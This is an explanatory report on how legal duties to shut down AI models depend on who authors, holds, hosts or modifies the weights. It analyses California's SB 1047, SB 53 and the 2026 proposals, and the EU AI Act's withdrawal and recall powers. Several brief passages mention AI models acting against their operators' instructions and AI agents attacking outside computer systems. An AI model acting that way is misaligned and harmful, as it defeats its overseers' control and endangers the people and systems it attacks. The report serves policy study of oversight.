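# How legal shutdown duties depend on who holds a model's weights

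## Model weights, the parties who hold them, and what a shutdown duty is

A shutdown duty is a legal duty to be able to stop an artificial intelligence model, or to stop it when a public authority gives the order. Lawmakers have been drafting such duties since about 2024 because they worry that a very capable model could help someone kill large numbers of people, or could start acting against the instructions of the people running it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, contained one. The European Union's AI Act gives regulators power to order a model off the market. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), still a bill, would bind large AI companies, and in June 2026 the US government got a similar result with an order against the AI company Anthropic. Each of these measures has to specify who must stop the model. This is usually clear for a factory or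 an aircraft, but a trained model is a file, and a dozen companies that have never dealt with one another may be running the same one.

### What a model is and what running it takes

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in a file. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes them as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Training changes these numbers repeatedly until the outputs are good, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Copying the trained weights costs almost nothing by comparison.

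Inference is the use of a finished model. A computer loads the weights into its processors' memory, converts a user's request into numbers, and calculates a response from those numbers and the weights. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can do this, but large models can need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them in any one inference, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported. At two bytes per number, the file takes up about 5.6 terabytes. At half a byte per number, it takes up about 1.4 terabytes, which is still far too much for a consumer graphics card, as 问舟 (2026) pointed out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, has the same number of weights. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers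 of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, K3 barely fits on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips and needs at least sixteen of the older B200s.

Only parties that own or rent data-centre equipment can run the largest models. This matters for shutdown law because it leaves fewer parties to regulate, and a regulator has some chance of finding them. But anyone who has the weights can rent the chips, and many models are much smaller. Among the ten most downloaded text-generating models in mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times the size of others.

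### Why stopping a model means stopping every copy

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 as a 1.56-terabyte download. On the same day, OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to companies running models, listed K3 from seven providers (Willison, 2026). Each provider loads the weights onto its own machines, so the other companies could have kept running K3 if Moonshot had switched off its servers that evening. The copies are not connected to each other, and the weights are numbers that include no program for contacting Moonshot or receiving its commands.

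Even on a single machine, stopping a model can mean ending the running process or deleting the weights file. Ending the process leaves the file on the disk, and an operator can start the model again soon afterwards. Deleting the file may not affect a process that has already loaded it into memory. A lasting shutdown has to deal with both the process and the file on every machine.

The number of machines involved depends mostly on how the model reaches its users. Customers who use a hosted API (an interface that lets their software send requests over a network) get answers but never receive the weights. A developer that offers its model only this way can monitor how people use it, revoke their access or discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these controls and adds that, once someone downloads the weights, the developer loses each of them "with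 respect to that copy". The developer keeps all of these controls over its own service.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Most such models do not meet the stricter definition of "open source", because their developers withhold the training data or code. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October 2026 through its own applications and API, and put the weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, on 5 November. Before 5 November, Moonshot could have ended public use of the model by closing its own service. Afterwards, it could have asked Hugging Face to remove the weights. Bengio and colleagues consider such a removal a real barrier to casual users, but not to a determined person who can find a copy elsewhere.

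### Author, holder, host and modifier

Several parties can be involved with one set of weights, as with Composer 2, a model that the coding-tool company Cursor launched in March 2026. Users spotted references to Kimi in the model, and Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. In a public message congratulating Cursor, which Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said Cursor had used K2.5 on the platform of a third company, Fireworks AI, under a commercial partnership.

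Moonshot is the author of K2.5 because it trained the model, and it remains the author whatever happens to the copies. Fireworks is a holder because it has a usable copy of the weights. It is also a host because it runs them on its machines and lets others use them over a network. Someone who downloads K2.5 but never runs it is a holder but not a host. Cursor is a modifier because it took another party's model and trained it further. Further training is called fine-tuning when it adapts a finished model with additional data. A programmer who types a question into Cursor's tool is only a user, and has no copy of the model to run once the service ends.

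A company can fill more than one of these roles. Moonshot, for example, is the author, holder and host of its own models. The line between modifier and author is less clear. Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, which makes Cursor look much like an author itself. A draft statute by the policy writer Dean Ball, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), defines whoever fine-tunes a model as the developer of the fine-tuned version. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that EU rules can also make a modifier the "provider" of a model.

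Each of these companies could switch off much less than its title suggests. Moonshot can stop K2.5 on its own servers, and Fireworks can stop whatever runs on its platform. Cursor can remove Composer 2 from its product, but K2.5 will keep running everywhere else. None of them can access the copy of the weights on the forgotten disk.

### Four duties that go by one name

The term "kill switch" covers at least four different obligations, and a party may be able to meet one but not another.

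Keeping the technical ability to stop a model is a standing duty, which applies before anything has gone wrong. Someone has to build the controls and be on hand to use them. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company would have to maintain the means to halt inference, cut off users and shut the model down. Ball's milder draft would require the biggest-spending developers to publish, among other things, whether and how they can promptly shut down "hosted copies". A host can satisfy either version at tolerable cost. An author that has published its weights can satisfy them only for its own servers. If a law required the same ability over all copies, an author could comply only by never publishing its weights.

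The duty to obey a shutdown order is separate from the duty to be able to shut a model down. An authority, rather than the company, decides that there is a danger and orders a particular party to stop. The House bill covers these orders in their own subsection, which also requires a company under an order to preserve the model's weights, presumably for investigators. A shutdown under the bill therefore stops the model from running but leaves the file intact. In practice, the two duties depend on each other. An order achieves nothing if the party lacks the ability to carry it out, and a company that has the ability but no duty to obey can decide for itself when the danger is bad enough.

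Withdrawal and recall come from product safety law. Withdrawing a product means ending its further supply, and recalling it means taking back or disabling what customers already have. These are different tasks for a toaster, but nearly the same for a model behind a hosted API. Closing the service does both, since customers never received the weights and have nothing to return. Once weights are published, the publisher can withdraw them by deleting the download page, but a recall would need the cooperation of every holder, and the publisher will not know who most of them are. Bengio and colleagues state that no wholesale rollback of existing copies is possible.

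Guarding the weights is meant to keep the number of copies small and their locations known, so that the other three duties can still be effective. It does not by itself stop a model from running. If a thief copies a lab's weights, the lab may still be able to shut down the model on its own servers while the thief's copy keeps running. Ball's draft refers to securing "unreleased" weights, and it makes sense for the duty to end at release, since there is little point in guarding a file that anyone may download.

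### Possession, custody and control

Laws that attach consequences to having a thing, such as a gun or a drug, use terms developed for physical objects. Custody is physically keeping an object, often for someone else, as a warehouse keeps its customers' furniture. Possession in the ordinary sense is holding an object or having it at hand, and intending to keep it there. Control is the power to decide what happens to an object, which a person can have from far away. Constructive possession is control that the law treats as equivalent to holding the object. In *Henderson v. United States* (2015), a case about a man who had surrendered his guns to the FBI, the US Supreme Court described it as having the power and intent to control an object without physical custody of it. The doctrine stops people from escaping a ban by leaving the object with a friend.

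The idea of constructive possession applies to weights fairly well, up to a point. If a lab keeps its model encrypted on rented servers and only the lab has the keys, the cloud company has custody of the disks, but a court would probably find the lab in constructive possession of the weights. Possessing a model and being able to stop it usually go together, but here the cloud company could stop the model by cutting the power, even though it might have no usable copy and so not be a holder. It might still be the party best placed to act in an emergency. If the Composer 2 weights sit on Fireworks' machines, whether Cursor is in constructive possession of them would depend on what the two companies agreed about access and deletion.

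Control is the hardest of these terms to define. In American civil lawsuits, a party must produce documents in its "possession, custody, or control", and courts disagree about what "control" means. Some require a legal right to obtain the document, while others accept the practical ability to get it. Ball's draft requires both, defining "material control" as the technical and operational ability to direct an AI system, together with the legal authority to do so, in the specific setting where the harm arose.

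A test that requires both authority and ability misses two parties. A thief has the ability but no authority, while an author who publishes under a licence may have some authority but no ability. For example, once the group revenue of a business that sells access to models passes $20 million in twelve months, the Kimi K3 licence requires the business to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Moonshot could in principle write a stopping clause into that agreement, but it would depend on the host to carry it out or on a court to enforce it. Licences have a poor record of restraining people unwilling to comply. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models served Chinese military purposes although their terms forbade it. Ball proposes his test only as one factor for courts to weigh in suits over harm, where missing the thief matters little because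 other law deals with thieves. A shutdown statute that copied the test would have a serious gap, because it would cover neither party.

The more serious problem is that a file can be copied while the owner keeps the original, so recovering a stolen file, unlike recovering a stolen car, may still leave the thief with a copy. American courts have already dealt with this difference in the case of Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer who uploaded the bank's trading code to an outside server before leaving in 2009. A federal appeals court overturned his conviction for transporting stolen property, reasoning that he had taken no physical thing and had not deprived Goldman of its code. In 2018 New York's highest court upheld his conviction under a state statute for the same upload, reasoning that the code on the server's disk was a tangible reproduction.

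A shutdown duty is awkward to apply in practice because thousands of parties may hold copies of the same weights at once. A holder that deletes its copy or hands over the disk has not shown that it made no other copies. Seizure is also less effective than it is for a gun, because it removes only the copies on the seized machine.

It is also unclear when a changed model still counts as the same model. Compressing Kimi K3.1 Pro to a quarter of its size changes its weights, and Cursor's training changed the weights of K2.5, so neither result matches the original file. Lawyers call both modified versions and plain copies derivatives, and each law defines the category differently. Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's outputs, copies no weights but can still pass on much of the ability.

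### Whom the duty could follow

In the Composer 2 case, a regulator might want to stop both models. An authorship-based duty, which falls on whoever trained the model wherever the copies are, would apply to Moonshot for K2.5 and, if modifiers count as authors, to Cursor for Composer 2. A possession-based duty would fall on Fireworks and everyone else with a copy, including the owner of the forgotten disk. A duty on hosts would also cover Fireworks, but not a firm that runs K2.5 privately for its own staff. A duty on sellers, or on whoever puts a model on the market, would fall on Cursor and perhaps on Moonshot, depending on whether giving weights away counts as supplying them.

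Legal shutdown duties do not always follow possession of a model, even though a party with no access to a running copy cannot stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act covers companies that operate a model and offer it to others through a hosted service or something similar, whoever trained it. The Office of Rep. Lieu, who introduced the bill, summarises it as a set of requirements for "covered developers", which suggests that the duty falls on whoever created the model.

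Where gaps arise depends on who has the shutdown duty. A gap exists when a dangerous model is running and no party that could stop it has a legal duty to do so. If only the model's developer had the duty, a dangerous open-weight model on a stranger's server would fall into a gap as soon as it was published.

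## California's SB 1047: shutting down only the copies the developer controls

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in the California legislature in February 2024. Both houses had passed it by 29 August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, so it never took effect. Its final text shows one way to write a shutdown duty that accounts for published weights. The bill would have required the company that trained a model to be able to shut down the copies it controlled, but not copies held by others.

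### Who counted as a developer

The final version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, using computing that cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The developer estimated this cost itself, using prices at the start of training. In *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a hearing that June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put the operations threshold at roughly ten times the computing used for any model then in existence.

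A "developer" was whoever performed the initial training of a covered model. Owning, hosting or downloading a model did not make anyone a developer.

Under SB 1047, a company that fine-tuned someone else's covered model would have become the developer of the result if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a sympathetic guide to the bill, mentions only the dollar threshold in its definition of a developer, stating that anyone who fine-tunes with less than $10 million of computing "has no obligations under the bill". At the prices the bill assumed, however, the operations threshold was harder to meet. If 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, 3 × 10^25 cost about $30 million, so a company could have spent $20 million on fine-tuning without becoming a developer. From 2027 a state agency could have changed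 the operations thresholds by regulation, but not the dollar amounts.

If Kimi K2.5 had been large enough to count as a covered model, Cursor would clearly have been the developer of Composer 2, which it built on K2.5. Cursor says its own training used about three times as much computing as the base model's. Cursor would have had its own duty to be able to shut down Composer 2, and Moonshot would have remained the developer of K2.5.

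### Copies, modified copies and a drafting slip

The bill called most other versions "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed without fine-tuning, for example by removing their safeguards. A fine-tuned copy was also a derivative if the fine-tuning used at most 3 × 10^25 operations. If the fine-tuning used more than that and cost more than $10 million, the copy became a new covered model with a new developer.

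The clause on fine-tuned copies appears to contain a mistake. It requires the fine-tuning to cost *more* than $10 million, so read literally, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $50,000 is neither a derivative nor a new covered model. The June draft had no cost condition in this clause, and the summary describes a derivative as a copy or modified version. The drafters probably added the $10 million condition to both definitions and forgot to reverse it in one of them. A court might have avoided the literal result by treating a lightly tuned copy as still the original covered model, since fine-tuning does not reduce the amount of original training.

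The slip matters because a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model a great deal. The committee's analysis cited OpenAI's guidance that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of text). Leaked specifications, which the committee treated with some caution, put GPT-4's training at 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many. The committee also doubted whether a developer could guarantee a model's safety against every modification below a threshold of nearly a third of the computing used to train the original model.

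### What the developer had to be able to stop

Before starting to train a covered model, its developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, the covered model if the developer controlled it, and all derivatives the developer controlled.

Suppose a lab trains a covered model, sells access to it through a hosted API and also publishes the weights. The lab would have to be able to stop its public service, the copies its own researchers use and any fine-tuned versions it runs. A university that downloads the weights holds a derivative, but the lab would not need a way to stop it because the lab does not control it. According to the summary, the same is true of published weights generally. The university would have no shutdown duty either, because it did not train the model. If its copy became dangerous, the only party with a duty might be a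 cloud company, since a separate clause required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off their customers.

The bill let each developer choose how to shut down its model and largely decide when to do so. The developer's safety protocol had to describe in detail the conditions under which it would shut the model down, and the developer had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. No state agency could order a shutdown, but the Attorney General could sue over a violation and ask a court for an injunction. Civil penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that had just crossed the cost threshold. A court could impose these penalties only if the violation had caused harm or created an imminent threat to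 public safety, so a developer that merely failed to build a shutdown system risked an injunction but not a fine.

The bill did not define "controlled". A court would have had to decide, for example, whether a lab controls a copy it has licensed to a cloud company under a contract the lab can end.

### From "custody, control, or possession" to "controlled"

The California Legislature amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, and changed its definition of a full shutdown more than almost any other part. Until June, a full shutdown meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer within the "custody, control, or possession" of "a person". Read literally, "a person" could be anyone, including a stranger who had downloaded the weights.

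The 5 June amendment to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) narrowed the definition of a shutdown from machines controlled by "a person" to those controlled by the original model's developer or the operator of a computing cluster. The definition included machines that someone else provided remotely by agreement, so a developer could not avoid the duty by renting servers. The duty to report safety incidents similarly covered the original model and any derivative in the developer's "custody, control, or possession", the same words used in the shutdown definition. The amendment also exempted models obtained under a licence that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor separately negotiated. This seems to describe an ordinary open licence, which anyone can accept by downloading the files.

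These changes did not satisfy the bill's opponents. According to the committee's analysis, the shutdown requirement had been a source of "constant consternation" among open-source developers. The California Chamber of Commerce, quoted at length in the analysis, read the bill as requiring developers to build shutdown capabilities into the models themselves. It feared that developers would be liable for later uses they could not control, and that this would discourage them from publishing weights. It argued that liability should fall on the user who intends harm, and it found the new licence exemption hard to interpret and inadequate.

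In response, the committee rewrote the definition to cover only derivatives that the developer controlled, and allowed developers to build the shutdown mechanism into the hardware that trains or runs a model. According to the analysis, the models that open-source users downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch". These changes answered the technical complaint fairly well. The committee's wording did not mention control of the covered model itself, but this probably made little difference because an unmodified copy counted as a derivative. The final text limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives "controlled by" a developer. The three nouns were also removed from the incident-reporting duty, which applied to the covered model and any derivatives under the developer's control.

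Narrowing "custody, control, or possession" to control alone would have changed the result in a few cases. If a customer stored its own encrypted, fine-tuned version of a model on the developer's servers, the developer would have had custody of the file but perhaps no power to run it. The June wording covered such a copy, but the final wording might not have. Dropping the reference to rented machines probably made little difference, since a developer would normally control a model it runs on rented servers.

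The definition of a developer also changed in June, but in the opposite direction. The 5 June text covered anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, with exceptions for computing clusters, application developers and others. The committee worried that a company like OpenAI could buy a computing cluster, train a model on it and claim the cluster exception. It also found that a developer could escape most of the bill by copying its model onto other machines, because the copy was a derivative and the duties applied mainly to originals. Its amendments closed both loopholes by making whoever did the initial training responsible for the model and its derivatives.

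The final bill therefore placed the shutdown duty on the party that trained a model and limited it to the copies that party controlled. Requiring both training and control left out some parties that either test alone would have covered. If a company bought a finished model outright, with every copy, it would control the model but would not be a developer because it had not trained it, while the seller would still be a developer but have no copies left to shut down. The June wording would have covered the buyer as an owner. The final bill let courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had structured themselves to avoid liability, but this would not have covered a genuine sale to an unrelated firm.

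### Duties that extended to copies outside the developer's control

SB 1047 required developers to consider what other people might do with their models. Before training a model, a developer had to write a safety protocol that included tests for whether the model's derivatives would pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from biological and certain other weapons, mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or largely unsupervised AI conduct, and other harms of similar severity. The tests had to account for later modifications and for the possible use of the model to create another dangerous one.

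Before releasing a model, the developer had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place against critical harm from the model and its derivatives, and to ensure that investigators could trace harmful actions back to the model or derivative responsible. The bill prohibited release if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm. All of these provisions covered derivatives whether or not the developer controlled them.

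The duty to guard against unsafe modification applied only to the covered model and to derivatives under the developer's control. A downloaded copy counted as a derivative outside that control, so a developer would not have had to stop a stranger from removing the safeguards on published weights, but it would have had to consider that possibility before publishing them.

This arrangement makes sense because a developer can still test a model, delay its release or decide against it until it publishes the weights. For open-weight models, the bill had to rely on its ban on dangerous releases, since the shutdown duty did not cover copies outside the developer's control. The weakness of the ban is that it depended on the developer's foresight. If someone discovered two years later how to make a published model give weapons advice, a developer that had taken reasonable care would have broken no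 rule and could not have stopped the copies.

The arrangement also left the Chamber's complaint about liability partly unanswered. The bill covered a harm only if the developer's creation, storage, use or release of a model had caused or materially enabled it. Publishing weights is a release, so a developer that had been careless beforehand could still have faced a lawsuit over a stranger's use of them. Supporters could reply that ordinary negligence law already made careless developers liable, as the summary points out. But an open-weight developer that read only the shutdown definition would have underestimated its legal risk.

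### The veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, and the shutdown duty was not among his main reasons. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", according to the passage of his veto message reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in *SB 53* (2025). In the message, he also criticised the bill for singling out the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and for ignoring whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. CalMatters summarised his position as a concern that the bill would curtail innovation.

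The objection about size also applies to the shutdown duty. A developer whose dangerous model cost $60 million to train would not have needed the ability to shut it down, even on its own servers. But a lower threshold would have covered many more companies, and the committee relied heavily on the high threshold to argue that the bill was not onerous.

### SB 53 and the disclosure that disappeared

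After the veto, Newsom convened an expert group on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, drew on the group's recommendations and relied mainly on transparency. In July 2025 the same Assembly committee proposed an amendment that would have required large developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control during a critical incident. The committee stressed that this was only a disclosure requirement and that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, would not require anyone to have this ability, so a developer without it could have complied by publishing that fact.

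The law that Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 omitted even this. It requires large frontier developers to explain how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but does not specifically require them to address shutdown. That month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the bill had changed since its earlier hearing to address opponents' concerns.

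The California Legislature's *SB 53* took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to that office within 15 days, and must alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets civil penalties, which the Attorney General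 enforces (Governor of California, 2025).

The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises California's legislature, describes SB 53 as largely a matter of public reporting. The law can still give a shutdown promise some legal force, because a large developer must comply with its own published framework. If the framework commits the company to maintaining an off switch, the company could face a penalty of up to $1 million for failing to maintain one. A company that makes no such commitment has no shutdown duty under SB 53. Neither does a company that only hosts other developers' models, since the law covers companies based on what they have trained.

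New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, but it contains no shutdown duty. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited releases that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have, but Hochul negotiated amendments that removed that ban. Under the June version, if a developer transferred all its rights in a model, the recipient would have taken over the developer's duties.

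### The emergency powers California proposed in November 2026

Newsom issued an executive order on AI safety in September 2026, after a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked outside computer systems. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) described the order as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years before. He asked a panel of four experts, among other things, how companies and the state could ensure someone could shut down a dangerous model before it did more harm.

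California released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says companies would have to develop "verified risk-containment protocols to shut down their models if needed". In an emergency, the state could order an immediate shutdown. The plan would also set mandatory baseline standards, require independent testing during training and deployment, and allow caps on the use of AI systems that design their own successors.

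The proposal goes further than SB 1047 in two respects. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could shut them down, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a reprint of a CalMatters report. Under SB 1047, an outside auditor would have checked compliance once a year. The larger change is the proposed order power, which would apply when a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong. SB 1047 would have left that decision to the developer unless the Attorney General could persuade a court to intervene.

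The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law", and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The bill's drafters will have to define "their models", which the governor's announcement does not do. If the phrase covers every copy of a model that a company trained, open-weight developers will object, as in 2024, that nobody can comply. If it covers only the copies a company controls, a state order could shut down a hosted service within hours but would not stop people who had already downloaded the weights from running the model. To reach those copies, the bill would have to bind the people running them as well.

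## The EU AI Act: withdrawal and recall duties for whoever puts a model on the market

California's bill would have placed the shutdown duty on the company that trained a model. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, follows product safety law, under which the company that first sells a toy or a machine in Europe remains responsible for it. The Act calls the company that first puts an AI model on the European market the provider. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can require only the provider to take a general-purpose AI model off the market.

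### Who counts as a provider

The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system or a general-purpose AI model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The definition applies even if the provider supplies it for free. A general-purpose model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A system is the product that a company builds on a model, such as a chatbot.

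Placing a model on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, so it happens only once. A lab that trains a model but never supplies it to anyone in the EU has not placed it on the market, and so is not a provider. Moonshot probably placed Kimi K3 on the EU market when it published the weights, although the download was free. Holding or hosting a copy of K3 does not make another company its provider, because that company did not develop the model.

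In *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission explains that it focuses on providers because companies that build products on a model need to understand it and rely on the provider to do so. This is a good reason to make the provider write documentation, but a weaker one to make it responsible for shutdown, since knowing how a model works does not help anyone stop a copy on somebody else's server.

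A company also counts as the provider if it pays a contractor to train a model and then sells the model under its own name. SB 1047 would probably have treated the contractor as the developer. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, a developer whose model ends up in another company's European product remains the model's provider unless it has explicitly excluded distribution in the EU. If it has excluded the EU, the duties presumably pass to the company that brought the model there.

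The Act's other main role is the deployer, which is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The Act also defines importers and distributors, but only of AI systems, so a company that only hosts someone else's general-purpose model has no role in the rules on models. If the company builds a product on the model and sells it under its own name, it may become the provider of that system, but the model's developer remains the provider of the model.

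### The power to order a withdrawal or recall

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate", request that a provider comply with its ordinary duties, reduce a systemic risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold.

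The Commission can demand measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition and is not limited to models with systemic risk. Read literally, it would allow the Commission to recall a fairly small general-purpose model that broke the documentation rules. A court would probably find such a recall disproportionate, but the broad wording could be useful if a model below the systemic-risk threshold turned out to be dangerous.

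A case would normally begin with a request for documents. The Commission can then evaluate the model itself, and to do so it can demand access through an API or to source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting any measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during it, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. Providers also have procedural rights under EU market surveillance law, normally including at least ten working days to respond before a measure is taken, with an exception for urgent cases.

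The Commission can enforce an Article 93 request with fines. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a request faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so the maximum for a company with €20 billion in turnover is €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

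The Commission can fine a provider that refuses, but neither article allows it to switch off the provider's servers or instruct the cloud company that runs them. A provider that considered its model worth more than the fine could keep it running, at least for a while.

The Commission has more power over systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, put the AI Office in charge of most systems whose provider, or a company in the same group, also developed the underlying model, such as a lab's own chatbot. If such a system breaks the Act, the AI Office can order its withdrawal or recall and impose penalties of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover for each day of non-compliance. These powers do not extend to unrelated companies that use the system, and national authorities still supervise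 those companies.

### What it would mean to recall a model

The Act defines withdrawal and recall, but only for AI systems. Withdrawal is any measure aiming to prevent a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. Recall applies to a system that deployers already use, and is any measure aiming to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable it. Article 93 applies both terms to models without redefining them. The 2026 changes left both definitions as they were, according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* page.

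The obvious solution is to apply the Act's definitions for AI systems to models by analogy. This works well for a hosted API, which the provider can close. If the provider has licensed the weights to a cloud company, it would have to get that company to stop running the model, and its power to do so would depend on their contract. The analogy is hardest to apply to published weights, because the provider has no way to recall every copy.

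However, a provider might not have to succeed. Both definitions cover measures "aiming" at a result, and the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent failures. A publisher that deleted its download page, warned known users and asked hosts to stop could argue that it had carried out a recall, even if thousands of copies were still running. The 2026 amendments, which ban systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, offer some support for this view. Their preamble says corrective measures against misuse should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, "such as open-source releases", and separately mentions providers that retain "effective control" through a platform. The passage does not concern Article 93, but it suggests that EU legislators expect less of a provider that has given its copies away.

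The analogy also leaves some users out. A recall applies to deployers' systems, and a person running a model at home for private purposes is not a deployer. A withdrawal applies only to the EU market, so a provider could comply by blocking European customers while the model continued to run in the United States, where someone could still use it to attack a European hospital's computers.

### Stop buttons in high-risk systems

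The Act requires an off switch only for high-risk AI systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for. The category includes certain biometric identification systems and safety components of medical devices. An ordinary chatbot is not high-risk merely because it uses a very capable model.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to supply a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a safe halt. Those people usually work for the deployer. This arrangement makes sense for a hospital, whose staff can stop a faulty diagnostic tool without waiting for its manufacturer. The button stops only the hospital's own system, not those of other customers. Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend their use of a high-risk system if they have reason to think it presents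 a risk.

*Article 20* requires a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, without waiting for an order, and to inform distributors and deployers. Under Article 93, the provider of a general-purpose model has to withdraw or recall the model only after the Commission requests it.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for systems with listed uses and in August 2027 for those in regulated products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were late, and the amending regulation of July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

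Even then, many older systems will be exempt, because the duties will cover a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A company that sells one unit before that date can keep selling units of the same type and model under the old rules. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

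A company that modifies another company's model can become the provider of a new one. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional.

For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25 operations. A company that further trains this model with 1.2 × 10^25 operations becomes a provider, while one that uses 8 × 10^24 does not. Cursor would clearly exceed its threshold with Composer 2, given how much training it says it added to the base model, Kimi K2.5. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, the Commission could order Cursor to withdraw it, and Moonshot would remain the provider of Kimi K2.5. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that a modifier's duties are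 limited to its modification.

The threshold is relative, so it rises with the compute used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10^26 operations, the threshold is 10^26, and a modifier could spend 9 × 10^25 operations without becoming a provider. That is nine times the amount that would create a presumption of systemic risk in a model trained from scratch. SB 1047 would have covered this modifier, because it set a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations, along with its cost condition.

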